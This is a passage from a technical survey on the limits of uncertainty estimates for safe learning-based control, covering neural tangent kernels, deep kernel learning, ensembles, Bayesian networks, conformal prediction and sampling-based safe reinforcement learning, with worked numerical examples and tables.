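The earlier Matérn rate for trials chosen without looking at the scores was (1/ε)^(2+d/ν) measurements. If B dominates the multiplier, this becomes (B/ε)^(2+d/ν). The table uses ν = 2.5 and ε = 0.1 and ignores constants.

| Inputs to the residual | B = 1 | B = 0.5 | Extra data to halve ε again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 250 million | 740,000 | 338 times as much |
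| 3 | 1,600 | 170 | 9 times as much |

A better physical model moves the problem one column to the right in the table, and knowing which inputs matter moves it down a row. Either change can make an impossible experiment practical. But the last column is the same for any B, so a better prior does not slow the growth in data for a given number of remaining inputs.

Learned priors have the same limit, and they also need old data near the settings being tested. SaMBO's 4,000 Camelback measurements can cover a two-dimensional search space thoroughly. In ten dimensions, balls of radius 0.1 around 4,000 points would fill at most a millionth of the unit cube. Away from the data, the prior reverts to an ordinary GP, which preserves safety but loses the speed advantage. In their appendix, Rothfuss and colleagues say they do not believe a method can overcome the curse of dimensionality and still assure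 safety without a further assumption, such as that all the variation lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

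## Kernels built from neural networks

In the kernels described so far, the similarity between settings is mostly fixed in advance, usually by distance. A neural network can learn this similarity from data, even when the inputs are images or dozens of sensor readings, but its predictions come without a confidence interval. Two constructions turn a network into a kernel so that the GP formulas can provide one. The neural tangent kernel describes how an extremely wide network learns, while deep kernel learning puts a GP on top of a network of ordinary size. In both cases, the standard confidence bound requires a kernel chosen before the measurements and a valid norm bound B.

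### The neural tangent kernel

Training adjusts a network's weights θ in many small steps. A step that raises the output f at an input x moves each weight in proportion to the derivative of f(x) with respect to that weight. The same step also changes the output at another input x′, by an amount proportional to

$$k(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta)$$

This inner product is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018.

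A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Let f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + a₂ max(0, w₂·x), with a₁ = 1, a₂ = −1, w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). The hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs. The derivative with respect to aⱼ is the output of unit j. The derivatives with respect to wⱼ are aⱼx if unit j is active and zero otherwise.

| Input | Derivatives for a₁, a₂ | For w₁ | For w₂ | Kernel value with (0.8, 0.6) |
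|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.6 | −0.8, −0.6 | 3.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | −0.6, −0.8 | 2.88 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8, 0 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0, 0 | 0.92 |

A small step that raises the output at (0.8, 0.6) by 0.03 therefore raises it by about 0.029 at (0.6, 0.8), but by only about 0.009 at (0.8, −0.6), where one unit is inactive.

In a network this small, training changes the weights so much that the derivatives change too, and the kernel with them. In a very wide network each weight barely has to move, so the kernel stays almost constant and training gives nearly the same predictions as kernel regression. With random initial weights, the kernel also approaches a fixed formula as the width grows. For one hidden layer of ReLUs and inputs scaled to length 1, that formula is

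$$k(x,x') = \frac{2(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi}{2\pi}$$

where φ is the angle between the inputs and the prior variance is 1. The correlation is 0.96 at 10 degrees, 0.80 at 30 degrees and 0.16 at 90 degrees. In the one-trial example from the first section, the GP would certify settings up to about 39 degrees from the tried one.

### Information gain that grows almost as fast as the data

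This kernel falls linearly from its peak at φ = 0, so it has a kink there and allows rough functions. *Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2022) bounds its information gain after n measurements by n^((d−1)/d), up to logarithmic factors, for d inputs. A very rough Matérn kernel (ν = ½) has the same rate on the surface of a sphere in d-dimensional space. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes this bound as the best known upper bound for ReLU networks.

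| Inputs d | Bound on γₙ | Effect of doubling the data on that bound | Data needed to halve √(γₙ/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^0.5 | 1.41 times as large | 16 times as much |
| 5 | n^0.8 | 1.74 times as large | 1,024 times as much |
| 20 | n^0.95 | 1.93 times as large | 1.1 trillion times as much |

For the neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network, the usual error bound γₙ/√n, where γₙ is the maximum information gain from n observations, does not shrink with more data when there are two inputs, and it grows when there are three or more. With twenty inputs, the Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 needs 1,024 times as much data to halve its error.

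Research on bandit algorithms ran into this problem. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a noisy reward, and its regret is its total shortfall compared with always picking the best option. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019) and *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) bound the regret after n picks by √n times a complexity measure of the kernel matrix that is closely related to information gain. The earlier paper notes that this measure can be much smaller than the number of weights, but in the worst case the bound grows like n^(3/2−1/d) for d inputs, or n^1.45 for twenty. Such a bound guarantees nothing, because even an algorithm that always picks the worst option has regret proportional to n.

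Kassraie and Krause reduced the bound to √(γₙn) by changing the algorithm to sort trials into groups, so that choices within a group do not depend on that group's noise, much like the batches described earlier. The average regret then shrinks in any dimension, but with twenty inputs it shrinks only as n^−0.025.

The algorithms in these papers maximize reward without a safety limit. A safe version could run SafeOpt with the fixed formula above as its kernel. The engineer chooses this kernel before the run, so SafeOpt's joint guarantee would apply if B is valid. But it would need as much computation as an exact GP and have the slow rates in the table. It would also lose the main advantage of a neural network, because a fixed kernel cannot learn which settings resemble each other.

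### The width that the theorems need

To apply the theory to a trained network instead of the fixed kernel, the network has to be wide enough for its kernel to stay nearly constant. The width that Kassraie and Krause require is of order

$$\frac{n^4 A^4 L^6}{\lambda_0^4}$$

for n trials, A options per trial and L layers. λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix over all the options, so it is at most 1 for a kernel with prior variance 1. With 100 trials, ten options per trial, two layers and λ₀ = 1, the expression gives 6.4 × 10¹³ units per layer. The networks in their experiments had 128.

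A realistic λ₀ makes the gap larger. If two candidates are one degree apart, the formula for one hidden layer gives them a correlation of 0.997, so λ₀ is at most 0.003. The required width scales with 1/λ₀⁴, so it increases by a factor of more than ten billion. SafeOpt needs a dense list of candidates for its safe set to grow, which conflicts with the width condition.

*Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) uses only the last layer for exploration, while the other layers learn features. Its regret bound still requires λ₀ to be positive and adds a condition on how steadily the network's gradients change.

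### A GP on learned features

Deep kernel learning doesn't require a wide network. A network g turns each input into a short list of numbers, called features, and an ordinary kernel compares the features:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x') = k\big(g(x),\,g(x')\big)$$

The formulas for the GP's mean and standard deviation stay the same. In *Promises of Deep Kernel Learning for Control Synthesis*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) illustrate the advantage with a two-input function made of sine and cosine waves. They trained the network on 1,000 samples and gave the GP 100. The deep kernel learned the repeating pattern, whereas an ordinary kernel with the same 100 samples related only nearby points and was less accurate.

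If g is fixed, the information gain depends on the number of features rather than the number of inputs. A linear embedding gives the same reduction, but here the features can be nonlinear functions of the inputs.

The saving again relies on the assumption that the true function f depends on x only through the features. If g gives two settings the same features, their correlation is 1 and their scores are equal under the model. If their true scores differ, f has no finite norm under the deep kernel.

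Nearly equal features cause almost as much trouble. Suppose a safe setting scores 2, an unsafe setting scores −1, and the network gives them a correlation of 0.9999. The norm of f is then at least 3/√0.0002, or 212. With a noise variance of 0.01 and β = 2, one measured score of 2 at the safe setting gives the unsafe setting a lower bound of 1.78, so the GP certifies the unsafe setting as safe. A β of 212 would prevent this, but an engineer who does not know the unsafe score cannot know that B must be so large.

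### Fitting the features to the same data

If training fits the features to the measured scores, the kernel itself depends on the noise, and the standard bound no longer applies.

One could try to make the bound hold for every kernel that training might choose by dividing the failure probability δ among the network's possible weight settings. A network with 1,000 16-bit weights has 2^16,000 settings, so this adds about 11,090 to the logarithm in β, which makes β exceed B by at least 149 when the noise limit R equals the GP's noise level. B would also have to be valid for whichever kernel training chooses.

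Programs usually fit a deep kernel by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the GP assigns to the measured scores. Up to a constant, its logarithm is

$$-\tfrac12\ln\det(K_n+\lambda I) - \tfrac12\,y_n^\top(K_n+\lambda I)^{-1}y_n$$

The second term measures how well the GP fits the data. The first is supposed to prevent overfitting by penalizing complex models, but Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) showed in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that it can encourage overfitting instead. If training can also scale the kernel's overall variance, the second term always equals −n/2 at the optimum. They argue that training then improves the likelihood mainly by shrinking the determinant, and that a flexible network can do so by correlating all the points with one another.

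Their simplest test used 200 measurements of a function with one input. The deep kernel produced a jagged fit and wild predictions outside the data, with correlations close to 1 everywhere. A plain network of the same design overfitted less. In safe learning, such correlations would have the same effect as variance starvation, because the learner could certify settings far away after one good trial.

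The overfitting also appeared in larger problems. In one, the team predicted people's ages from 23,708 photographs, using a network they had already trained and then tuned further as part of a deep kernel. When they increased the number of images per training step from 100 to 200, the training objective improved from 1.03 to 1.43, but the log-likelihood of test images fell from −4.74 to −10.43. Small random batches reduced the overfitting, and freezing the trained network gave better age predictions. Averaging over many plausible sets of weights eliminated the overfitting in the one-input test, but the accurate averaging method they used is too slow for large data sets.

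Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, dispute the explanation. The best overall variance depends on the kernel's other settings and on the scores, so a measure of fit re-enters the likelihood through the determinant term. They add that the original argument would also predict extremely long length scales for ordinary GPs, which do not occur in practice. Their algebra weakens the claim that the determinant dominates but doesn't change the measured overfitting. They accept that marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to performance on new data, and they list freezing a trained network among the options.

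A safe learner starts with very few measurements, all near its seed, and small data sets make overfitting more likely. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) notes that neural networks easily overfit small data sets, and that a deep-kernel GP can overfit them while appearing to have low complexity.

### Planning for cars with three and five state coordinates

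Reed and colleagues used frozen networks to plan for simulated machines with unknown dynamics and a few possible actions. A typical task was to reach a goal without touching an obstacle.

1. For each action, train a network to predict the next state, then freeze it.
2. Fit a GP to a small subset of the data, using the network's outputs as its inputs.
3. Divide the state space into boxes. Use bound propagation to limit the network's output on each box, and from that limit the GP's mean and variance.
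4. Calculate upper and lower limits on the probability of moving from each box to every other box.
5. In each box, choose the action that maximizes the worst-case probability of completing the task. Split the most uncertain boxes and recalculate.

The table shows results after two rounds of splitting. The second-to-last column gives the share of the state space from which the plan has a calculated success probability of at least 95 percent.

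| System | State coordinates | Data per action | Data in each GP | Share of states | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear test system | 2 | 1,000 | 100 | 73% | 13 minutes |
| Simple car | 3 | 10,000 | 400 | 43% | 7.5 hours |
| Car with second-order dynamics | 5 | 50,000 | 250 | 44% | 5.7 hours |

For the simple car, an ordinary GP took 82 hours and covered 37 percent of the states. For the five-coordinate car, the team could not run the ordinary GP. The method still relies on boxes. It used 42,633 for the five-coordinate car, about a tenth as many as a uniform grid of the finest boxes would need.

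The guarantee assumes the Bayesian case described earlier, in which the true dynamics are a random draw from the GP with the deep kernel. The network's training data included the GP's data, so the kernel was not independent of the noise in those data.

The theorem also treats the model's error as a new random draw at every step, although a real machine's dynamics do not change between attempts. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the dynamics allow a manoeuvre. Treating ten attempts as independent draws would give a 99.9 percent chance of at least one success, but the true chance is 50 percent.

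In the most accurate version, which produced the results for both cars, the GP for each state coordinate receives only one number, the network's own prediction of that coordinate. Two states with the same prediction therefore have a correlation of 1, so a measurement at one determines the value at the other. This particularly strong assumption is correct only if the network makes the same error at both states.

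The intervals failed in one case, for one of the four actions in the two-coordinate system. Only 21 percent of them contained the true value within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95 percent. Adding a layer or changing the training settings raised this to more than 95 percent. The team could detect the problem because they knew the true system, but a safe learner would not know it.

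### Separate data, frozen features and bounded noise

A cleaner procedure trains the network on one data set, freezes it, and fits the GP only to a second. The deep kernel is then fixed before the GP's measurements begin, so the standard bound applies with any valid B, even during a SafeOpt run. The first data set must exist before the first trial, so it would come from a simulator, an older machine or cautious operation. If it contains only safe behaviour, the network may never learn the features that distinguish a safe setting from an unsafe one.

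The frozen network can also replace the physical model h in a residual model, with an ordinary GP modeling the network's error. The GP's kernel compares the original inputs, so the network cannot make different settings look identical. For the five-coordinate car, Reed and colleagues compared the largest errors and standard deviations over 100,000 test points.

| Model | Largest prediction error | Largest standard deviation |
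|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GP | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Network plus a GP for its error | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Deep kernel with one feature per coordinate | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Using a GP to model the network's error avoids the deep kernel's riskiest assumption but keeps the ordinary GP's large standard deviation. The confidence interval could still be narrower than the ordinary GP's, because the norm bound applies only to the network's error.

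Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024), in *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, derived a narrower interval for noise that never exceeds a known limit σ_v. At any single input x, with probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction error is at most

$$\sigma(x)\sqrt{B^2-c^*} + \sigma_v\,\|z(x)\|\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}$$

Here z(x) contains the weights of the measured scores in the prediction, and c* is the part of B² that the data account for, which the program finds by solving an optimization problem. Like the earlier bounds without an information gain term, this bound requires trial locations that do not depend on the noise, so a safe learner could use it only in batches. A second version replaces the noise term with the worst possible effect of the noise, σ_v Σ|zᵢ(x)|, and holds with certainty if B is valid.

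For the five-coordinate car with noise of up to 0.2, the average bounds on the summed error of all coordinates were as follows.

| Kernel | Chowdhury and Gopalan, 95% | New bound, 95% | New bound, certain | Actual error of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | 22.6 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 0.51 |
| Deep | 6.8 | 0.46 | 1.48 | 0.06 |

The improvement from the deep kernel depends on its norm bound, B. Reed and colleagues argue that the deep kernel can plausibly use the same B as the ordinary kernel because it tends to correlate points more strongly. They do not prove this, and strong correlation between settings with different scores raises the norm, as in the example where it reached 212.

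They also used the bounds to certify a simulated pendulum and a linear system with four coordinates. Their certificate is a barrier function, which is small at the starting states and at least 1 outside the safe region. If its expected value rises by at most b per step, the probability of leaving the safe region within N steps is at most its starting value plus bN. For the pendulum, b was 0.000001 with the 95 percent bound and 0.077 with the bound that holds with certainty. Over ten steps, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is more than 99.9 percent with the first bound and only 23 percent with the second.

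The proof of the higher figure needs another step. A barrier certificate requires the error bound to hold at all states simultaneously, but the 95 percent applies to each state separately. Reed and colleagues use the largest bound within each region, which gives every state there the same interval but does not make the intervals hold simultaneously. Dividing δ among 10,000 grid states would make the bound hold at all of them simultaneously, and would raise the factor √(2 ln(2/δ)) only from 2.7 to 5.1. States between grid points would need a further allowance based on slope limits, as in the grid check of a Lyapunov function.

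## Ensembles and Bayesian neural networks as measures of uncertainty

A deep kernel still uses a GP and requires the computation that comes with it. Many researchers who model complicated machines drop the GP and estimate uncertainty from neural networks alone. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) attributes this change to GPs' limited capacity to model complex dynamics. The two main options are an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, and a Bayesian neural network.

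### Separating noise from lack of knowledge

A probabilistic neural network outputs a mean μ_e and a variance σ_e² for each quantity it predicts. Training makes the measured data as probable as possible under these outputs, so the variance should settle at the size of the noise. An ensemble trains E such networks from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. The combined variance is

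$$\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sigma_e^2 + \frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^2$$

where μ̄ is the average of the means. The average of the variances estimates the noise, and the spread of the means estimates what the networks have not learned.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) trust the model only where the noise's share of the total variance exceeds a chosen threshold. The rest of the variance comes from the spread of the networks' predictions. Suppose five networks each report a noise variance of 0.04. At one state they predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1, so the spread adds only 0.004 and the noise's share is 0.91. At another they predict 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, so the spread adds 0.5 and the share is 0.07.

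A Bayesian neural network replaces the separate copies with a probability distribution over the weights. Bayes' rule gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under it, and predictions average over this distribution. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, f(x) = wx. If the data leave w with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 at x = 1 and of 1 at x = 10.

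No such formula exists for a network with thousands of interacting weights. A common approximation gives each weight an independent normal distribution, and another switches off random units at each prediction. In 2020 Andrew Foong and colleagues proved that, for networks with one hidden layer, both approximations can miss the extra uncertainty in a gap between two clusters of data. Sampling the weights with long random walks is more accurate but much slower.

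### Computing cost as data grow

For a machine with twelve state coordinates and four commands, a network with two hidden layers of 200 units has about 48,000 weights if it outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each measurement in each pass through the data. The table assumes five networks, 100 passes, 100 billion operations per second, and a GP that uses the same kernel for all coordinates.

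| Measurements | Factorize the GP's matrix | Train the ensemble | Operations per GP standard deviation | Operations per ensemble prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 milliseconds | 1.5 seconds | 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁵ |
| 10,000 | 3 seconds | 15 seconds | 10⁸ | 5 × 10⁵ |
| 100,000 | 56 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 39 days | 24 minutes | 10¹² | 5 × 10⁵ |

The GP trains faster up to about 21,000 measurements. It also incorporates a new measurement exactly, while the networks need further training. A Bayesian network with independent normal weights stores two numbers per weight, and averaging over five draws of the weights takes about as long as running five networks. An extra input adds only 200 weights per network. The ensemble therefore solves the computing problem but does not reduce the data needed to cover a large space.

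### What replaces the norm bound

A model is calibrated, in the sense that a certificate needs, if with probability at least 1 − δ

$$|f(z)-\mu_n(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(z)$$

for every state and action z that the learner may visit, and after every number of measurements n. For a GP, this inequality is a theorem, given the kernel, the norm bound B and the noise limit. For an ensemble or a Bayesian network, it is an assumption. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) calls the assumption very common and notes that the one-step predictions of neural networks "can be recalibrated".

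B may also be wrong, but it concerns only the machine, and an engineer can question it before the run. Whether the calibration assumption holds also depends on the random initial weights, the training method and when training stops, and it must hold again after every retraining. A GP with a standard kernel also returns to its prior standard deviation far from the data, whereas the networks in an ensemble need not disagree there.

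### Five networks that agree and are wrong

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual expectation that members of an ensemble converge to the same predictions where there are data and disagree elsewhere. A simple case shows how this can fail.

Suppose a machine's safety score is f(x) = x for settings between 0 and 1, and x − 4(x − 1)² above 1. The threshold is 0, and all the data lie between 0 and 1. Five networks fit straight lines with slopes of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so they may well continue these lines beyond the data. If they do, their predictions at x = 2 range from 1.96 to 2.04, with a standard deviation of 0.028. With β = 2, the lower bound is 1.94, which certifies the setting, but the true score is −2. The interval would contain the true score only if β were at least 141.

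More data between 0 and 1 would bring the five slopes closer together but leave the error at x = 2 unchanged. A GP with the quadrotor's Matérn kernel, a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 0.25 would predict almost 0 at x = 2, with a standard deviation of almost 1. Its lower bound would be about −2, so it would not certify that point as safe.

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement among ensemble members can reflect the training procedure instead of missing knowledge. In one construction, a hidden bit largely determines the label at a query point, but the available data carry no information about the bit. The best prediction is 50 percent, and well-trained networks all converge to it. As Young trained ensembles of eight networks on this problem, their estimate of missing knowledge fell from 0.231 to 0.00035, while the true value stayed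 at 0.368. The remaining uncertainty looked like noise, although a few measurements at the query point would have revealed the bit.

Young also analyses linear models with more weights than measurements. The variance among their predictions at a new input is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale quadruples the reported variance even when the data and the machine are unchanged.

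### Tests on learned dynamics

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published ensemble of five predictors for a four-legged robot on 20 separate stretches of recorded motion from ten episodes. Disagreement among the predictors identified the worse predictions well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error over 100 steps. However, the size of the disagreement was badly wrong. An interval of one standard deviation should contain the truth 68 percent of the time.

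| Ensemble | Steps ahead | Share of errors within one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1 | 16% |
| Published | 100 | 4.6% |
| Published, each member fed its own predictions | 100 | 33% |
| Five separately trained networks, each fed its own predictions | 100 | 60% |

The last row comes from only four stretches of motion in two held-out episodes. The share was 48 percent with three separately trained networks and all ten episodes held out in turn.

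Singh traces the problem partly to the design. The five members share 89 percent of their parameters, so their predictions can differ only in how they process the shared part's output. The published code also feeds the average prediction back to every member, which stops disagreement from building up over a long forecast. The noise estimate fails separately, because the code compares the measurement y with a random draw from the predicted distribution. The expected squared error of that draw is (μ − y)² + σ², which training can always reduce by shrinking σ to zero.

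The ensemble's developers use disagreement among its members as a penalty in training and do not offer it as a calibrated interval. Nobody recorded which episodes they trained the ensemble on, so some of these tests may have used training data. For models that Singh trained, testing on training data made the 100-step intervals look better than they were.

Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested how ensemble disagreement responds to a change in physics. They trained three networks to predict from camera images how a block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. In familiar conditions, disagreement among the networks had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the error in the block's predicted position one step ahead, and of 0.22 by step 15. They then made the floor slippery partway through each of 200 runs. The position error rose to 2.79 times its usual size, but disagreement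 fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A change of lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its usual level.

The networks receive three successive frames, which show how the block is moving, but they hardly use this information. Replacing the earlier frames with copies of the current one changed the prediction error on the slippery floor by less than 3 percent. All the training data had the same friction, so predicting well did not require learning its effects. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more varied ensemble would not help, because no member represents the change in friction. Their networks were trained for only about 5 percent as many steps as the published model, but that model did not use the block's motion either.

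A GP would do no better on the slippery-floor test, because its standard deviation depends only on where the measurements were taken and its theorem assumes that the function stays the same. The same problem affects any certificate that is still used after conditions have changed from those under which its data were collected. The robot's 16 percent coverage at one step, however, is a failure under ordinary conditions.

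In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement among five networks had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error when the actions came from a policy for the task, but 0.027 when the actions were random. Random actions are closer to the unfamiliar behaviour an explorer faces.

### Rescaling on held-out data

If intervals are too narrow on held-out data, one can multiply them by the factor that restores the right coverage. Singh's published ensemble needed a factor of 6.6 at one step, 31 at 100 steps and 42 at 368, so each forecast length needs its own factor. With factors fitted on nine episodes and tested on the tenth, intervals of one standard deviation came close to the right coverage at every length tested. Intervals of two standard deviations contained only 84 percent of the errors at 100 steps, instead of 95 percent, because large errors were more common than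 in a normal distribution. For new models tested on episodes outside their training data, the rescaled intervals met the target in only 72 of 180 checks.

Rescaling also corrects only errors that appear in the held-out data. In the example with five networks, the average prediction would exactly match held-out measurements between 0 and 1, so the fitted factor would be small and the setting x = 2 would still pass.

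### Conformal prediction and data that the learner chooses

Conformal prediction gives a coverage guarantee for any model, without a kernel, a norm bound or normally distributed errors.

1. Set aside n measurements that played no part in training.
2. Compute the model's error on each, usually divided by its reported standard deviation.
3. Sort these scores and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 scores and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest.
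4. Use that score as the multiplier for the next prediction.

The next interval then contains the measured value with probability at least 1 − α, provided the old and new data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Because this probability is an average over situations, intervals with 95 percent coverage can still miss every time in the rare states where the machine is close to falling. Nor does the guarantee provide what a Lyapunov certificate needs, which is a bound that holds at all states simultaneously.

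Exploration breaks exchangeability because the learner uses old results to choose new trials. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) calls this dependence feedback covariate shift. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the resulting loss of coverage by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. If a new policy changes the distribution of errors by 0.1 on this measure, coverage can fall from 95 to 85 percent. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) widens the safety margin after each policy update, in proportion to the change in the policy. This requires a known limit on how strongly the surroundings react.

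In theory, weighting the scores can restore the guarantee exactly. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) weight each old score by the probability that its measurement would have come last, given all possible orderings. The general formula requires the joint probability density of the data and a sum over every ordering, and 20 measurements have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings. When the learner draws its trials from distributions it knows, the unknown parts of the formula cancel, and practical versions approximate the rest.

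The weights also limit how far such a learner can change its policy. In the simplest version, the weight of a trial is its probability density under the new policy divided by that under the old one. With 99 old scores whose weights average 1 and α = 0.05, a new trial with a weight above 5.2 gets an infinitely wide interval. Suppose the old policy draws each coordinate of an action from a normal distribution, and the new one shifts every coordinate by half a standard deviation. A typical new action then has a weight of 1.3 with two coordinates, 12 with twenty and 518 with fifty, so its interval is infinitely wide in the last two cases.

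Choosing a policy because its intervals look safe creates a further dependence that invalidates their coverage. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by calibrating the choice itself. The method caps the new policy's probability of each action at a multiple of a safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It raises the cap until the weighted estimate of the risk reaches the user's limit α. If the loss is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one, the expected loss is at most α + max(α, 1 − α)ε, where ε measures how much the chosen cap depends on any one measurement. For α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, this is 6.9 percent. This bound requires exact weights, but the experiments use approximate ones. In a simulated sequence-design task, more than 80 percent of the uncontrolled policy's proposals became infeasible, while the controlled versions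 kept the rate near the chosen limits.

Even when the expected cost is low, the outcome for a particular data set can be bad. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) therefore bounds the probability that the chosen policy's risk exceeds α. The guarantee is asymptotic in the number of rounds, so it gives no definite bound for the early trials, when a safe learner has the least data.

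Online conformal methods react to mistakes instead of modelling the shift. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) raise β after each unsafe trial and lower it slightly after each safe one. If violations accumulate too quickly, β becomes infinite and the learner returns to its safe seed. With noise-free safety measurements, the share of unsafe trials over the whole run stays below a chosen level for any safety function. A level of 1 percent allows five unsafe trials in 500. This is a strong result for machines that survive a violation, but it does not help if the first one destroys the machine.

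### Verifying a learned stochastic model

Bound propagation can bound the output of a network with fixed weights over a whole region of inputs, as in the Lyapunov checks. For a Bayesian network, the proof also has to cover the random weights. In 2020 Matthew Wicker, Luca Laurenti and colleagues did this with interval propagation. They took boxes of weight values, bounded the output over each box and all inputs in the region, and added up the probabilities of the boxes in which the output is always safe.

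The number of weights now acts as a dimension. With 48,000 independent weights, a box that contains each weight with probability 0.999 contains all of them with probability 10⁻²¹. To cover 95 percent of the distribution with one box, each interval must extend about 4.9 standard deviations in each direction, which makes the limits on the output loose.

Barrier functions, which Reed and colleagues used with their GP bounds, extend the proof to many steps. If the barrier starts at zero and its expected rise under the model is at most 0.0001 per step, the model's probability of leaving the safe region within 100 steps is at most 1 percent. If the real next state can differ from the model's by up to 0.001, and the barrier changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the bound for the real system is 11 percent. With an error of 0.01, the bound exceeds 100 percent and provides no guarantee.

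Reed and colleagues take the allowance for model error from a GP theorem, but Frauenknecht and colleagues have to assume it for their ensemble. They prove that their predicted sets contain every state the machine can reach, provided that the model is unbiased and does not underestimate the noise wherever it passes the noise-share test. On a simulated cart-pole, 100,000 trajectories stayed inside the predicted sets, but the team assumed that the model was reliable there and that the limits on noise and curvature were known. Five networks that agree on a wrong prediction would pass the same test, and the method would then certify the wrong set of states.

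## Safe reinforcement learning with ensembles

Researchers have used ensembles for safe reinforcement learning on simulated humanoids and a real race car. The algorithms behind these results usually have a GP version with a safety theorem and a neural network version that can handle larger machines, but the theorem seldom covers the second version. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) presents both versions of its algorithm, SBSRL.

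### Testing a policy on many possible machines

SBSRL improves a policy over a series of episodes, each T time steps long. Every step yields a reward and a cost, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget b. A GP's confidence interval allows infinitely many dynamics, and finding the ones under which a policy's expected total cost is highest is generally intractable, so SBSRL checks a finite sample of dynamics instead.

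1. Before the first episode, draw M functions from the GP prior. Each is a complete guess at the machine's dynamics.
2. Before every episode, clip each function to the GP's confidence intervals so far. A guess that contradicts the data moves to the edge of the interval.
3. Consider only policies whose expected cost is at most b − Δ under all M functions. Of these, keep the ones whose predicted path collects enough uncertainty, measured by adding up the GP's standard deviations along it. Run the one with the highest predicted reward.
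4. Add the new measurements to the GP and return to step 2. If no policy passes both tests, drop the uncertainty test and return the best policy that remains.

The safety argument needs one of the M functions to lie within a small distance ζ of the real dynamics, in every state coordinate and for every state and action. If the GP's intervals are valid, clipping can only bring that function closer to the truth. The margin Δ covers the remaining difference. For p state coordinates, a largest cost per step of c_max and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w, it is

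$$\Delta = \zeta\sqrt{p}\;\frac{T^2 c_{\max}}{\sigma_w}$$

At each step, the close function's prediction of the next state is off by at most ζ√p. Because noise makes the predicted and true next-state distributions overlap, this error changes the expected future cost by at most T c_max ζ√p/σ_w. Summing over T steps gives Δ.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy that SBSRL runs has an expected cost of at most b. One δ covers the GP's intervals and the other covers the random draw of functions. The guarantee holds jointly for all episodes, but it bounds only expected cost, so the cost of a single episode can still exceed b.

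### How many guesses the theorem needs

The required number of functions is

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\left(1-\exp\left(-p\left(\tfrac12B^2+\varphi(\zeta)\right)\right)\right)}$$

B is the norm bound on the prior model's error. The small-ball exponent φ(ζ) sets the probability, exp(−φ(ζ)), that a random draw for one coordinate stays within ζ of its mean everywhere. The table uses B = 1, φ = 2 and δ = 0.05. Its last column gives the chance, by the same formula, that 30 draws include a close one.

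| State coordinates | Functions needed | Guaranteed chance with 30 functions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 440 | 18% |
| 4 | 66,000 | 0.14% |
| 7 | 1.2 × 10⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
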